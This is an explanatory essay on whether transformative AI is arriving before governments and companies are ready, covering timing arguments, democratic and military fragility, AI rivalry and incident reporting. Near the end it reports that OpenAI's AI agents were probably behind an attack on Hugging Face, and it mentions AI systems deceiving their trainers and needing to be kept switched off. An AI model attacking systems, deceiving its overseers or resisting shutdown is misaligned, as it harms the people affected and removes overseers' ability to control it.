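# Is transformative AI arriving before institutions are ready? How to judge the timing

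## What does it mean for AI to arrive before institutions are ready?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Much of the debate about it is over what such systems will do and who will control them. A narrower debate is over whether they will arrive before governments, companies and international bodies can cope with them, and whether any other date would be better.

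Two proposals from 2026 disagree about how long to wait for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. In July the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying it until 2040 so that the world is ready, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compared humanity to a heart patient who will die without a risky operation. He calculated that people alive today should often accept a high probability of catastrophe rather than wait long. A reader could agree that institutions are badly unprepared and still side with either proposal.

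### The basic terms

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) adopts a definition of transformative AI based on its effect, which must be a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Steam power helped move millions of people from farms to factories over a few generations, and AI would have to cause change on that scale. A program that saves an office some hours a week by drafting letters and booking flights would not meet the definition.

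*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1997) defines superintelligence, in terms later writers still use, as an intellect that far outdoes the most gifted humans at nearly everything, including original science, sound judgement and dealing with other people. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. Companies don't qualify either, nor does the scientific community, because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it. AI could be transformative without being superintelligent if competent systems became cheap enough to use everywhere. The difference matters for institutions because tax and welfare offices would handle mass unemployment, whereas a system that can outwit everyone would require somebody with the authority to keep it switched off.

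Institutional readiness means the ability of governments, companies and international bodies to detect the dangers of powerful AI, decide what to do, act in time, and share the benefits. A town's fire service needs similar abilities. It needs alarms, because even an excellent fire engine is of little use if nobody reports the fire. It also needs a dispatcher who can send an engine without waiting for approval, a crew that arrives in time to save the building, and coverage of poor streets as well as rich ones.

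A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive, and a short timeline means soon. It resembles the date a builder gives for finishing a kitchen, in that one date stands for a spread of possible dates and the date tends to move. By 2022 the researcher Ajeya Cotra had brought her median forecast for transformative AI forward from 2050 to 2040, according to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*

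Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Michael Bess (2020) describes a hard takeoff as swift and radical, a rupture in history, and a soft one as slower and more incremental. These are also called fast and slow takeoffs. Both can reach the same level of AI capability, but a slow takeoff gives people more time to prepare.

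The last two terms are state risk, which accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition, and step risk, which comes from making a transition, however long anyone waited beforehand. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and uses asteroids as an example of state risk. If nobody tries to deflect them, the chance that one of a certain size hits Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one hits by 2029.

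A driver with a worn tyre faces a state risk, because every mile adds a little to the chance of a blow-out. Changing the wheel at the side of a motorway is a step risk, which the driver runs once. Sitting in the car for an hour first does not make the change safer unless something useful happens in that time, such as daylight or a recovery truck arriving. State risks are therefore a reason to leave the dangerous condition soon, but step risks give no general reason to hurry or wait, because the right choice depends on what happens during the wait.

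Writers usually treat the launch of the first superintelligence as a step risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that total risk would probably stop rising after the launch, either because a catastrophe had already happened or because an aligned superintelligence (one whose goals fit human interests) would prevent any others. Much of this follows from defining an aligned superintelligence as harmless and powerful enough to remove every other danger. There may also be no single launch. Bostrom concedes that superintelligence could arrive through a continuous series of advances and deployments, but he keeps the discrete launch as a simplification. If it does arrive gradually, each release is a small step, and the months between releases are a state with its own hazards.

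### Three senses of "too early"

People who say that AI is coming too early may be making any of three claims. The first is that institutions will fall short of some required level of readiness when AI arrives. The second is that the arrival date is worse than other dates that are still possible. The third is that AI's arrival will be worse than it would have been in a different history, such as one where governments had started preparing in 2014.

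A variant of Bostrom's surgical comparison, with invented numbers, shows how the first claim can be true while the second is false. A hospital has a rule that no surgeon may perform a certain operation with a death rate above 2 per cent. Its only surgeon loses 10 per cent of patients, though her death rate falls by one percentage point a month. A patient who needs the operation has a 5 per cent chance of dying each month without it. By the hospital's rule, the surgeon is not ready. But operating today gives the patient a 90 per cent chance of survival, while waiting a month gives 0.95 × 0.91, or about 86 per cent, and each further month of waiting lowers the chance again.

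The third claim may also be true. Perhaps two years ago the hospital employed a colleague who lost only one patient in a hundred. That would be a good reason to ask why the colleague left, but it wouldn't help anyone decide when to operate.

If the patient's monthly danger is instead 0.5 per cent and everything else stays the same, waiting a month gives 0.995 × 0.91, or about 90.5 per cent, so waiting is now slightly better. The surgeon is as unready as before, and only the danger to the patient has changed. Evidence that governments are unprepared therefore cannot by itself establish that a later arrival would be better. Judging that also requires knowing whether and how quickly they are improving, and what dangers people face in the meantime.

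The AI Futures Project's proposal is an example of the second claim, since it gives a better date. It depends on the world using the extra years well. The fact that governments are unready today is no evidence that they would use a decade well, and might be mild evidence that they would not.

There is a further complication in the words "still possible". Bostrom splits the time until launch into two parts:

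$$T = T_{\text{agi}} + T_{\text{pause}}$$

Here $T_{\text{agi}}$ is the time until AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as humans across a wide range of tasks) first becomes technically deployable, and $T_{\text{pause}}$ is any further delay that people choose before deploying it. He thinks $T_{\text{agi}}$ is hard to change by much, because technical difficulty and competitive investment largely determine it, but that company leaders or policymakers may have real control over $T_{\text{pause}}$. Someone who accepts this will regard many later dates as out of reach. For that person, "2040 would be better" moves from the second claim to the third and expresses a regret. Much of the disagreement over timing is about which dates are still possible.

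The first claim depends on what level of readiness is required. Unless that level is stated, "not ready" can mean anything from a minor administrative gap to the lack of a government. In *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn derived a set of considerations that deserve extra weight in long-term AI policy, but said that turning them into concrete policy options would take additional work.

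### Date, speed and the state of the world

A complaint about timing can also be about something other than the date. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August. Someone who thinks the bomb came at a bad time might mean that 1945 was too soon for any system of international control, that three weeks between test and use left no time for deliberation, or that the middle of a world war was a terrible setting. A later date would have helped with the complaint about the war only if the war had ended by then, and it might not have lengthened the time between test and use at all.

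Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the problem of speed by compressing the developments of 1925 to 2025 into a decade. These include jet aircraft, penicillin, oral contraceptives, the discovery of DNA's structure and the atomic bomb. Institutions would have had a tenth of the time for each adjustment. Relative to events, a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate would be as slow as one that takes a century now. Moving such a decade from the 2030s to the 2050s would not make adjusting easier unless institutions became faster in the meantime.

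Date, speed and the state of the world are separate in principle but tend to change together. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, gives his argument that better computer hardware brings machine intelligence sooner and probably also creates a larger hardware overhang, a stock of computing power ready for the first capable system to use. A larger overhang would make takeoff faster, leaving less opportunity to respond.

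AI can also change the world into which more powerful AI arrives. Bostrom considers the possibility that systems just short of AGI will spread the ability to make new bioweapons, destabilise political processes, or raise the geopolitical stakes enough to trigger a major war. In that case, AGI would launch into a more dangerous world than today's. Comparing two arrival dates by imagining today's world at both ignores this change.

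### From cultural lag to the choice of a date

The worry that society adapts too slowly to new technology is older than computers. In *Social Change* (1922), the sociologist William Ogburn argued that tools, machines and other material things change first, and the laws and customs that have to fit them change later. He called this delay cultural lag. In one of his examples, factory machinery was injuring American workers in large numbers by the 1870s, but the states began passing workers' compensation laws only in about 1910. In the meantime, an injured worker usually had to sue the employer, and often lost.

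Ogburn treated unreadiness as a period with a measurable length, in this case about forty years, during which identifiable people suffer the consequences. But historians can measure a lag only after it has ended. Applying the idea to transformative AI also assumes that institutions will have time to catch up afterwards, which the people most worried about superintelligence deny.

Preparing earlier is hard because of what David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), called the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, people could easily change its course but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A city council in 1905 could have kept cars out of the centre with a by-law if it had seen any reason to. By 1960, people had chosen their homes, jobs and shops on the assumption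 that they could drive. The dilemma implies that institutions cannot achieve some kinds of readiness in advance, however much they spend.

Collingridge's dilemma fits AI only in part. People have been writing about the dangers of superintelligence for decades, so the general problem was foreseeable, but the details are still missing. In Bostrom's model, safety researchers have to work without the systems that will matter most until AGI exists, and he expects a burst of progress once they can study the real thing. His model adds a hopeful element to the dilemma, a short period in which people have the knowledge and can still act on it, provided that someone holds back deployment.

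Legal scholars turned the matter into a comparison of rates. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert edited a volume in 2011 on what they called the pacing problem, the growing gap between emerging technologies and their legal and ethical oversight. Marchant located the trouble in two places. Legislators write statutes as if technology stood still, and the legislatures, agencies and courts that might update them are themselves getting slower. An American statute of 1986, for instance, allowed investigators to obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant, at a time when few people left mail on a provider's server for that long. Whereas Ogburn described a lag that eventually closes, two diverging rates produce one that keeps growing. (Pacing in current AI policy means something else, namely deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, which is one proposed remedy for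 the pacing problem.)

All of these writers took the arrival of the technology more or less as given and asked how society should respond. Bostrom began the same way. In 1997 he estimated the processing power of the human brain at between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, extrapolated the growth in computer speed, and argued that superintelligence would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. People could change the date a little by giving the work more or less funding, but he did not ask whether they should.

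Bostrom cites his own 2003 paper as showing that even very long delays could in theory be right if they lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent disaster. His 2014 book gave the question of timing a structure by distinguishing state risk from step risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argued in 2022 that most other researchers were still forecasting the arrival of superintelligence "as if it were a fixed and inevitable moment in the future" and seldom asked which date would be desirable. Bostrom's 2026 paper treats the launch date, or at least the final pause before it, as a choice.

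### What a judgement on timing has to contain

Choosing a date, or even judging one to be bad, requires four things. One is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, preferably with probabilities spread over a range of years, because people given a single year tend to plan for that year.

A judgement also needs a measure of readiness and a stated level that counts as ready. It has to use readiness at the expected date of arrival, and today's readiness is only a starting point for estimating that. The measure should cover how institutions act as well as what they have on paper. For example, a government with excellent safety tests is not ready if it has no power to stop a launch. Bostrom says the value of safety tests depends crucially on whether decision-makers are willing and able to let the results affect deployment.

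Calling AI's arrival "too early" also requires naming a comparison date, explaining how the world could get there, and describing what condition it would be in by then. The AI Futures Project's 2040 is at least specific enough for critics to dispute.

Finally, judging the timing requires a moral standpoint. On a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, delay is harmful because, as Bostrom notes, about 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might prevent many such deaths. On an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who may exist in the future, a delay of a few decades can be worth accepting for a slightly better chance that there is a long future at all. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adopts the first view, and in his preface to the forum version he warns that deciding which timeline is best all things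 considered would require bringing in other important factors.

Even within the person-affecting view, no single launch date is best for everybody. An eighty-year-old with heart failure and a healthy twenty-year-old could agree on every forecast and every measure of readiness, and the twenty-year-old would still have good reason to want a later launch.

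## Is transformative AI arriving in an unusually fragile period?

In January 2025 the columnist Ezra Klein wrote in the New York Times that "AI is breaking through at the same moment the international system is breaking down". His essay (reprinted in the NZ Herald) described a United States in which party leaders and billionaires had stopped resisting the president, a rivalry with China in which both sides meant to be ready for war, a warming climate, and falling birth rates. He thought any one of these would have been plenty, and they were all happening at once.

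The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a similar complaint in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. He writes that a handful of companies are racing to build AGI with little outside oversight, while society's core institutions are growing weaker and relations between countries are tense, with little cooperation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees "two barely controlled AI races", one among about five companies and one between the United States and China, and compares the present with the years before the Cuban missile crisis.

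Klein is mostly describing bad luck. Aguirre and Ferguson think AI is itself one of the things making the world dangerous. If they are right, a later arrival might come at an equally tense time.

Whether the period is "unusually" fragile depends on the comparison. Almost any year looks bad beside the 1990s, so 1962 and 1983 are harder tests of the claim. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. Six weeks later some Soviet commanders may have feared that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for a real strike, though historians still disagree about how seriously they took the threat.

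### Democracy

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts to rate countries. Its main index combines the quality of elections, the strength of judicial and legislative limits on the executive, and equal civil liberties into a score from 0 to 1.

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that democracy is back to its 1978 level "for the average global citizen". That figure weights countries by population, and the weighting makes a large difference. If every country counts equally, democracy is back to its 1995 level, 10 per cent below its 2012 peak. Weighted by population, it is 30 per cent below its 2003 peak. Weighted by size of economy, it is more than 36 per cent below its 2000 peak and at its lowest for over fifty years.

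The gloomier accounts of democratic decline largely reflect changes in a few big countries. The share of people living in autocracies rose from 50 per cent in 2005 to 74 per cent in 2025. India accounts for most of the rise because it has more than a sixth of the world's population and V-Dem, which counted it as a democracy in 2005, now counts it as an autocracy.

An average over all countries is probably the wrong measure for AI, because the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, matters far more. Nord and colleagues put American democracy back at its 1965 level and no longer class the country as a liberal democracy. Their measure of how far the legislature constrains the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over a century. That fall is worrying for institutional readiness, since Congress would have to pass any national law that binds the AI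 companies. Their scores for American elections stayed stable.

Freedom House, an American research and advocacy group, finds the same trend using a different method. In *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) it gives each country up to four points on each of 25 indicators of political rights and civil liberties. Scores fell in 54 countries in 2025 and rose in 35, the twentieth year in a row in which declines outnumbered gains. The American score was 81 out of 100, down from 93 in 2005. The share of people living in countries rated Free has dropped from 46 to 21 per cent in two decades, according to Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026). India's downgrade to Partly Free explains much of this drop as well.

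Established democracies have held up better than these totals suggest. Of the 87 countries that Freedom House rated Free in 2005, 76 have stayed Free throughout. The losses were heaviest among countries that were initially Partly Free. Of these, 19 have become Not Free, and few of those 19 are near the frontier of AI. Freedom House also rates people's rights rather than how well governments perform, so China's score of 9 does not show how fast Beijing could shut down a data centre.

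Some political scientists doubt that democracy has declined much worldwide. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng set aside expert ratings and used measures that require less judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, whether rulers evade term limits, and how many journalists governments jail or kill. They found little sign of global decline over the previous decade. They raise the possibility that the experts have become more pessimistic, perhaps because they read so much about democratic decline.

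Researchers at V-Dem replied that such indicators miss how elected leaders now weaken democracy, for instance by pressuring broadcasters and ignoring the legislature while still holding elections. The two methods would disagree about the United States in 2025. A count of lost elections and broken term limits would show almost nothing wrong, but V-Dem's experts found the steepest fall in the country's modern history. Little and Meng's data ends before 2025, so it can't be used to tell which result is right. Little and Meng's doubt is a good reason to distrust "back to 1978" as a precise statement about the world. It is a weaker reason to doubt the American decline, because anyone can check part of it, such as the longest government shutdown in the country's history.

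### War

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 65 armed conflicts involving at least one government in 2025, the most in a series that starts in 1946 (*UCDP*, 2026). It counts a conflict when the fighting kills at least 25 people in a year, and a war when the toll reaches 1,000. Thirteen of the conflicts were wars, the most since 1992. Organised violence of every kind, including massacres of civilians, killed about 244,600 people that year.

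The number of conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, including those between Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and India and Pakistan. The total number of conflicts has risen only slightly. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2025) counted 59 in 2023 and 61 in 2024.

The conflict totals slightly exaggerate how peaceful the past was compared with today. The United Nations had 110 members in 1962 and has 193 now, so more governments exist to have conflicts. One country can also have several conflicts. Siri Aas Rustad notes in *Conflict Trends* (2026), a study for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), that the 65 conflicts took place in only 35 countries, with five in Myanmar alone. The rise in deaths is harder to explain this way. Rustad gives about 153,000 battle deaths for 2025 and says that more people died in battle in the past five years than in the previous twenty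 combined. Most of the 2025 deaths came from the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which the two countries together lost at least 94,700 people.

How unusual this is depends on whether war has been in decline, which is an older debate. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence of all kinds has long been falling relative to population. In a 2014 Slate article, he and Andrew Mack put battle deaths at almost 30 per 100,000 people a year during the Korean War, in single digits in the 1970s and 1980s, and below 1 in the twenty-first century. The 153,000 deaths in 2025 come to about 1.9 per 100,000. That is well above the rate in the quiet years after 2000 and probably well below the rate in 1983, when Iran and Iraq were fighting one of the bloodiest wars of the twentieth century.

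The computer scientist Aaron Clauset asked whether the relative peace between states since 1945 could be luck. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), he modelled the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 as a random process whose underlying rate and severity never change. Such a process produces peaceful stretches like the one after 1945 fairly often. He estimated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before anyone could distinguish it from chance.

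The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). He compared the number of times states used force with the number of pairs of states in a position to fight each other. The rate fell after the Cold War, but he found no long decline before that, and no trend towards less deadly wars.

If Pinker is right, the surge in conflict in the 2020s has interrupted a long improvement and needs an explanation. If Clauset is right, it may not need one, because a process that produces long quiet periods by chance also produces clusters of wars. The world of 2005 would then have been less safe than it looked, and today's world would be less of a change from it.

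These counts are little use for detecting a crisis that doesn't lead to fighting. Enemy fire killed one American during the Cuban missile crisis, the pilot Rudolf Anderson, so October 1962 would rank among the calmer months of the Cold War by death toll.

### Nuclear danger

New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump had not accepted Vladimir Putin's proposal to keep the limits for another year, according to an AFP report published by SpaceWar. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in *The Aftermath* that no treaty capped strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972.

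New START's expiry removed less in practice than the headlines implied, because much of the treaty's value lay in inspections and exchanges of data, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Washington and Moscow also had no binding limits on offensive missiles in 1983. The SALT I limits had run out in 1977, and SALT II, signed in 1979, never came into force, but both governments chose to observe the limits anyway. Negotiators discussed a similar arrangement in February 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) cites reports that the two sides agreed to keep talking, though it expects both to deploy more weapons.

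The most famous summary of nuclear danger is the Doomsday Clock, which a board of experts at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets each year. In January 2026 the board moved it from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*). It stood at 17 minutes at the end of the Cold War.

| | October 1962 | Autumn 1983 | Latest |
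|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday Clock | 7 minutes to midnight | 4 minutes to midnight | 85 seconds to midnight |
| Nuclear warheads worldwide (estimates) | about 29,000 | about 60,000 | about 12,300 |
| Treaty cap on the two largest strategic arsenals | none | none in force, but both sides kept to SALT limits | none |
| V-Dem average, counting every country equally | below the 2025 level | below the 2025 level | back at the 1995 level |

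Only the first row, the Clock, makes the present look clearly worse than 1962 and 1983, and it is the weakest measure in the table. The Clock has no unit, so its settings cannot be compared exactly. If they could, January 2026 would be five times as dangerous as the missile crisis, which hardly anyone believes. The Clock did not move in October 1962 because the crisis ended before the board could act. At the next change, in 1963, the Bulletin moved the hands back to 12 minutes to midnight.

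The Clock is also flawed as evidence for Klein's claim that AI is arriving at a dangerous time, because its setting partly reflects the dangers of AI itself. *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (UChicago News, 2026) reported that the board's reasons included AI and disinformation as well as expiring nuclear treaties and climate change.

The board's reasoning about nuclear weapons alone is more useful. In *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026), the Bulletin points to military operations in three theatres during 2025 that took place under the shadow of nuclear weapons, each with some risk of escalation. Warhead totals don't measure that risk. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits arms control with dramatic cuts since the Cold War, but the remaining 12,300 warheads are enough for a catastrophe, and the chance of their being used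 depends more on how governments behave in a crisis than on how many there are.

That chance is hard to compare across decades because incidents can stay secret for years. Petrov's false alarm became public only in the 1990s, and the public may not learn of some incidents from 2025 until the 2040s. Based on what is known, the present is more fragile than any time between the end of the Cold War and about 2020, but there is no good evidence that it is more fragile than 1962 or 1983.

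### Why the two might coincide

Chance deserves more credit than it usually gets. The arrival of transformative AI is a process lasting years, so a bad period has many opportunities to overlap with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a calm world has a 5 per cent chance of turning tense in any given year, and that AI takes 15 years to go from promising to transformative. The chance that the world turns tense at some point in that window is

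$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 0.54$$

On these numbers, the coincidence is slightly more likely than not. It becomes even more likely when a writer can choose among several kinds of trouble, as Klein could with war, democracy, climate and birth rates. People also write about coincidences that frighten them rather than reassuring ones. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, a peaceful year, but it's hard to imagine anyone writing a column then about the fortunate timing.

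Another possibility is that the fragility and the progress in AI share a cause. Cold War rivalry, for example, produced both the danger of nuclear war and much of the money for AI. In 1983, the year of Petrov's false alarm, the American defence department launched its Strategic Computing Initiative, a large programme to build intelligent machines for military use. The blogger Anatoly Karlin points out in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* that military funding dominated advances in computing until the 1980s and that private capital does so now. This link has therefore weakened, though governments still care a great deal who wins the race to build AI.

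A more modern candidate is the internet. AI companies train on text from it, and many people blame it for weakening newspapers and dividing voters. If it were the main cause of democratic decline, the most connected countries should have suffered most. But Denmark, Sweden and Norway are among the most connected countries and have V-Dem's three highest scores. It would also be difficult to blame social media for the largest one-year fall that Freedom House recorded for 2025, in Guinea-Bissau, where armed men stormed the election commission and destroyed ballots during a coup.

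The rise of China better explains why international tension and rapid AI progress have coincided. Economic growth made China a serious rival to the United States, including in AI, which accounts for some of the tension and some of the speed. But China's rise explains little about the conflicts in Sudan and Gaza, which contributed heavily to the violence of 2025.

### Could survivors be seeing a biased sample?

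Karlin's own, much stranger explanation starts from the "anthropic shadow", the idea that people can never find a record of an event that would have prevented them from existing. A species looking at its past will therefore tend to underestimate how often extinction threatens. Karlin extends this to the future. He argues that if AGI is close and very dangerous, then in many of the histories where humanity survives, a lesser catastrophe will have set AI back first. His two main candidates are a US-China war over Taiwan and AI-linked bioterrorism. People in such a history would see tension rising beforehand, as people do now.

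A small calculation shows where the argument gets its force. Let $p$ be the chance of such a setback, $s_R$ the chance that humanity survives AI after one, and $s_N$ the chance that it survives without one. Among the histories in which humanity survives, the share that contain a setback is

$$\frac{p\,s_R}{p\,s_R + (1-p)\,s_N}$$

If $p$ is 10 per cent, $s_R$ is 50 per cent and $s_N$ is 5 per cent, the answer is about 53 per cent. (These numbers are also invented.) So more than half of surviving futures would have a war or a plague in their history, even though only a tenth of all histories contained one.

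This reasoning is sound for the historian, but people in 2026 do not yet know whether they are in a surviving history. To cover them, Karlin uses the strong self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if your present moment of experience were drawn at random from all such moments, past and future. He thinks most moments belong to histories with long futures, so yours probably does too.

Taken by itself, the assumption supports the opposite conclusion. A randomly drawn moment is much more likely to fall in 2026 if humanity is about to die out than if it has trillions of lives ahead of it, so finding yourself in 2026 is evidence that humanity will die out soon. Philosophers call this the doomsday argument. Karlin avoids it by supposing that future minds will remember or simulate people of our time in vast numbers, so his conclusion also depends on that supposition.

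One commenter on Karlin's post also objects that a five-year delay, Karlin's own guess for a conventional war over Taiwan, would add far too few observers to matter. The commenter says the argument needs a delay of something like a thousand years at roughly the present level of civilisation. Another commenter says the theory rewords a belief that God protects humanity from extinction.

Karlin's explanation is by far the weakest of these for now, and he concedes that it could be false. He wrote after most of the events it is meant to explain, and almost any frightening news would have fitted it. He does make one risky prediction: by the early 2030s, a catastrophe short of extinction will probably have delayed AGI. If powerful AI arrives without such a catastrophe, that will be evidence against his explanation.

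The original anthropic shadow has a more modest use in judging how dangerous past nuclear crises were. Nobody would be left to remember a nuclear war that killed everyone, so the fact that people survived the crises of 1962 and 1983 is weaker evidence that those crises were safe than it seems. The correction is probably small, because most nuclear war scenarios leave many survivors.

### Rivalry over AI as a source of tension

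The remaining explanation is that AI itself is creating some of the tension. Ferguson gives the most detailed version. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model that had found serious flaws in some of the world's most widely used software. Anthropic expected others to take six to eighteen months to match it. Ferguson argues that during that time Beijing cannot rule out a crippling American cyberattack. Beijing also knows that the American advantage in computing power depends on advanced chips, nearly all of them made in Taiwan. China's position may weaken the longer it waits.

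Ferguson therefore thinks that Xi Jinping may move against Taiwan before its January 2028 election. China might only start collecting customs duties on Taiwan's imports instead of invading, leaving the United States to decide whether to fight over the duties. Ferguson also thinks that press reports almost certainly exaggerate what AI did for American forces in the 2026 Iran war, but that they almost certainly frighten America's adversaries anyway.

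Aguirre reaches a similar conclusion by listing the ways a race for AGI can end. The racers may stop by agreement or under outside pressure, one may win and stop the others, they may destroy each other's ability to continue, or several may reach superintelligence together. A country that sees its rival about to win has a strong motive for sabotage or an attack, and Aguirre thinks no existing institution could house such a project without provoking one. His argument depends on governments believing that AGI would be decisive, because a government that sees AI only as a useful export industry would not have this motive.

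There is little direct evidence for this explanation. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that the odds of an invasion of Taiwan had gone up. The announcement is some evidence, since it shows what the moderator thought plausible, but it doesn't show how Beijing actually behaves.

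Ferguson's preferred analogy, the American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, supports him only in part. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States, but it did blockade Berlin in 1948, which is somewhat like the customs dispute he imagines.

Competition over AI can't have caused most of the fragility that Klein describes, mainly because much of it began too early. Democracy peaked in 2000, 2003 or 2012, depending on which of V-Dem's averages one uses, and Russia invaded Ukraine nine months before the first chatbot to reach a mass audience appeared in late 2022. PRIO attributes the return of conflict between states to geopolitical rivalry, border disputes and regional escalation, and hardly any of the fighting in 2025 was about chips. Fragility also affects AI development, since Klein treats the contest with China as a reason why neither country will slow down.

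AI is a much more serious explanation for tension between the United States and China in the next few years, because the incentives Ferguson describes grow as AI becomes more powerful. Evidence could eventually distinguish this explanation from the simpler one, that the tension comes from China's rise. If AI is driving the tension, Chinese pressure on Taiwan should increase after a new American model or a tighter chip ban, and ease when the ban is loosened. If the cause is China's growing strength, pressure should increase as its navy grows, regardless of what AI companies do. But Karlin expects China to become able to dominate the waters around Taiwan between the mid-2020s and the early 2030s, when many people also expect AGI, so a crisis in those years would fit either explanation.

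## How far have governments and companies prepared, and which is likely to come first?

A crisis over Taiwan would be less dangerous if the governments involved could tell what a new AI model can do, stop a reckless developer and contact each other quickly. Institutional readiness has five parts: noticing a danger, judging it without depending on the company responsible, having the authority to stop a developer, talking to rival states, and absorbing economic shocks.

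Failure at one of the five jobs can undo success at the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has an 80 per cent chance of working by 2030 and that the chances are independent. The chance that all five work is then 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33 per cent. Some dangers require fewer of them. Dealing with mass layoffs, for example, does not require a hotline to Beijing.

### Noticing a danger

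Governments get most of what they know about the most powerful models from the companies that build them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has encouraged those companies to police themselves.

California has made some of this reporting compulsory. Since January 2026, its law SB 53 has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours instead of 15 days. Illinois also has a law on advanced AI, SB 315. In the European Union, companies with the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay.

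Two incidents in 2026 suggest how long the process takes in practice. An attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, began on 11 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, found on 20 July that its AI agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Independent investigators published their findings on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began.

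The other case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The intrusion happened on 18 June, and the Australian government received a report of it on 10 September, 84 days later.

The Hugging Face case went faster partly because the victim itself announced the attack and nobody had to inform a ministry first. Stricter reporting deadlines might not have helped Australia. The deadlines in California and New York start when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that discovers an intrusion after eleven weeks can report it the next day and still comply. Neither state's law requires anyone to tell the Australian government. Two cases are too few to give a typical delay, and response times can't be measured for incidents that nobody has noticed yet.

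Governments do better where they already employ specialists. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), part of a weekly series on AI developments, describes a joint statement by three American security agencies on recent advances in breaking encryption. Several large technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The National Security Agency, one of the three, thinks AI developers' discoveries have made the move more urgent, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026). The agency has employed codebreakers since 1952, but no government has comparable experience in determining whether an AI system is deceiving the people who trained it.

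### Judging a danger independently

The most thorough outside look at an AI company so far took place at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent four researchers for 11 weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They saw results from unreleased models, interviewed staff, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI.

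Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed more than half of the evidence that the investigators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster.

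McCandlish's argument is reasonable, but it would matter less if METR had someone else to give the evidence to. Bank examiners also see secrets that would help a bank's competitors. They can act on those secrets while keeping them confidential, because they work for a regulator with legal powers. METR's main power is to publish, so a company that redacts the evidence weakens the whole check.

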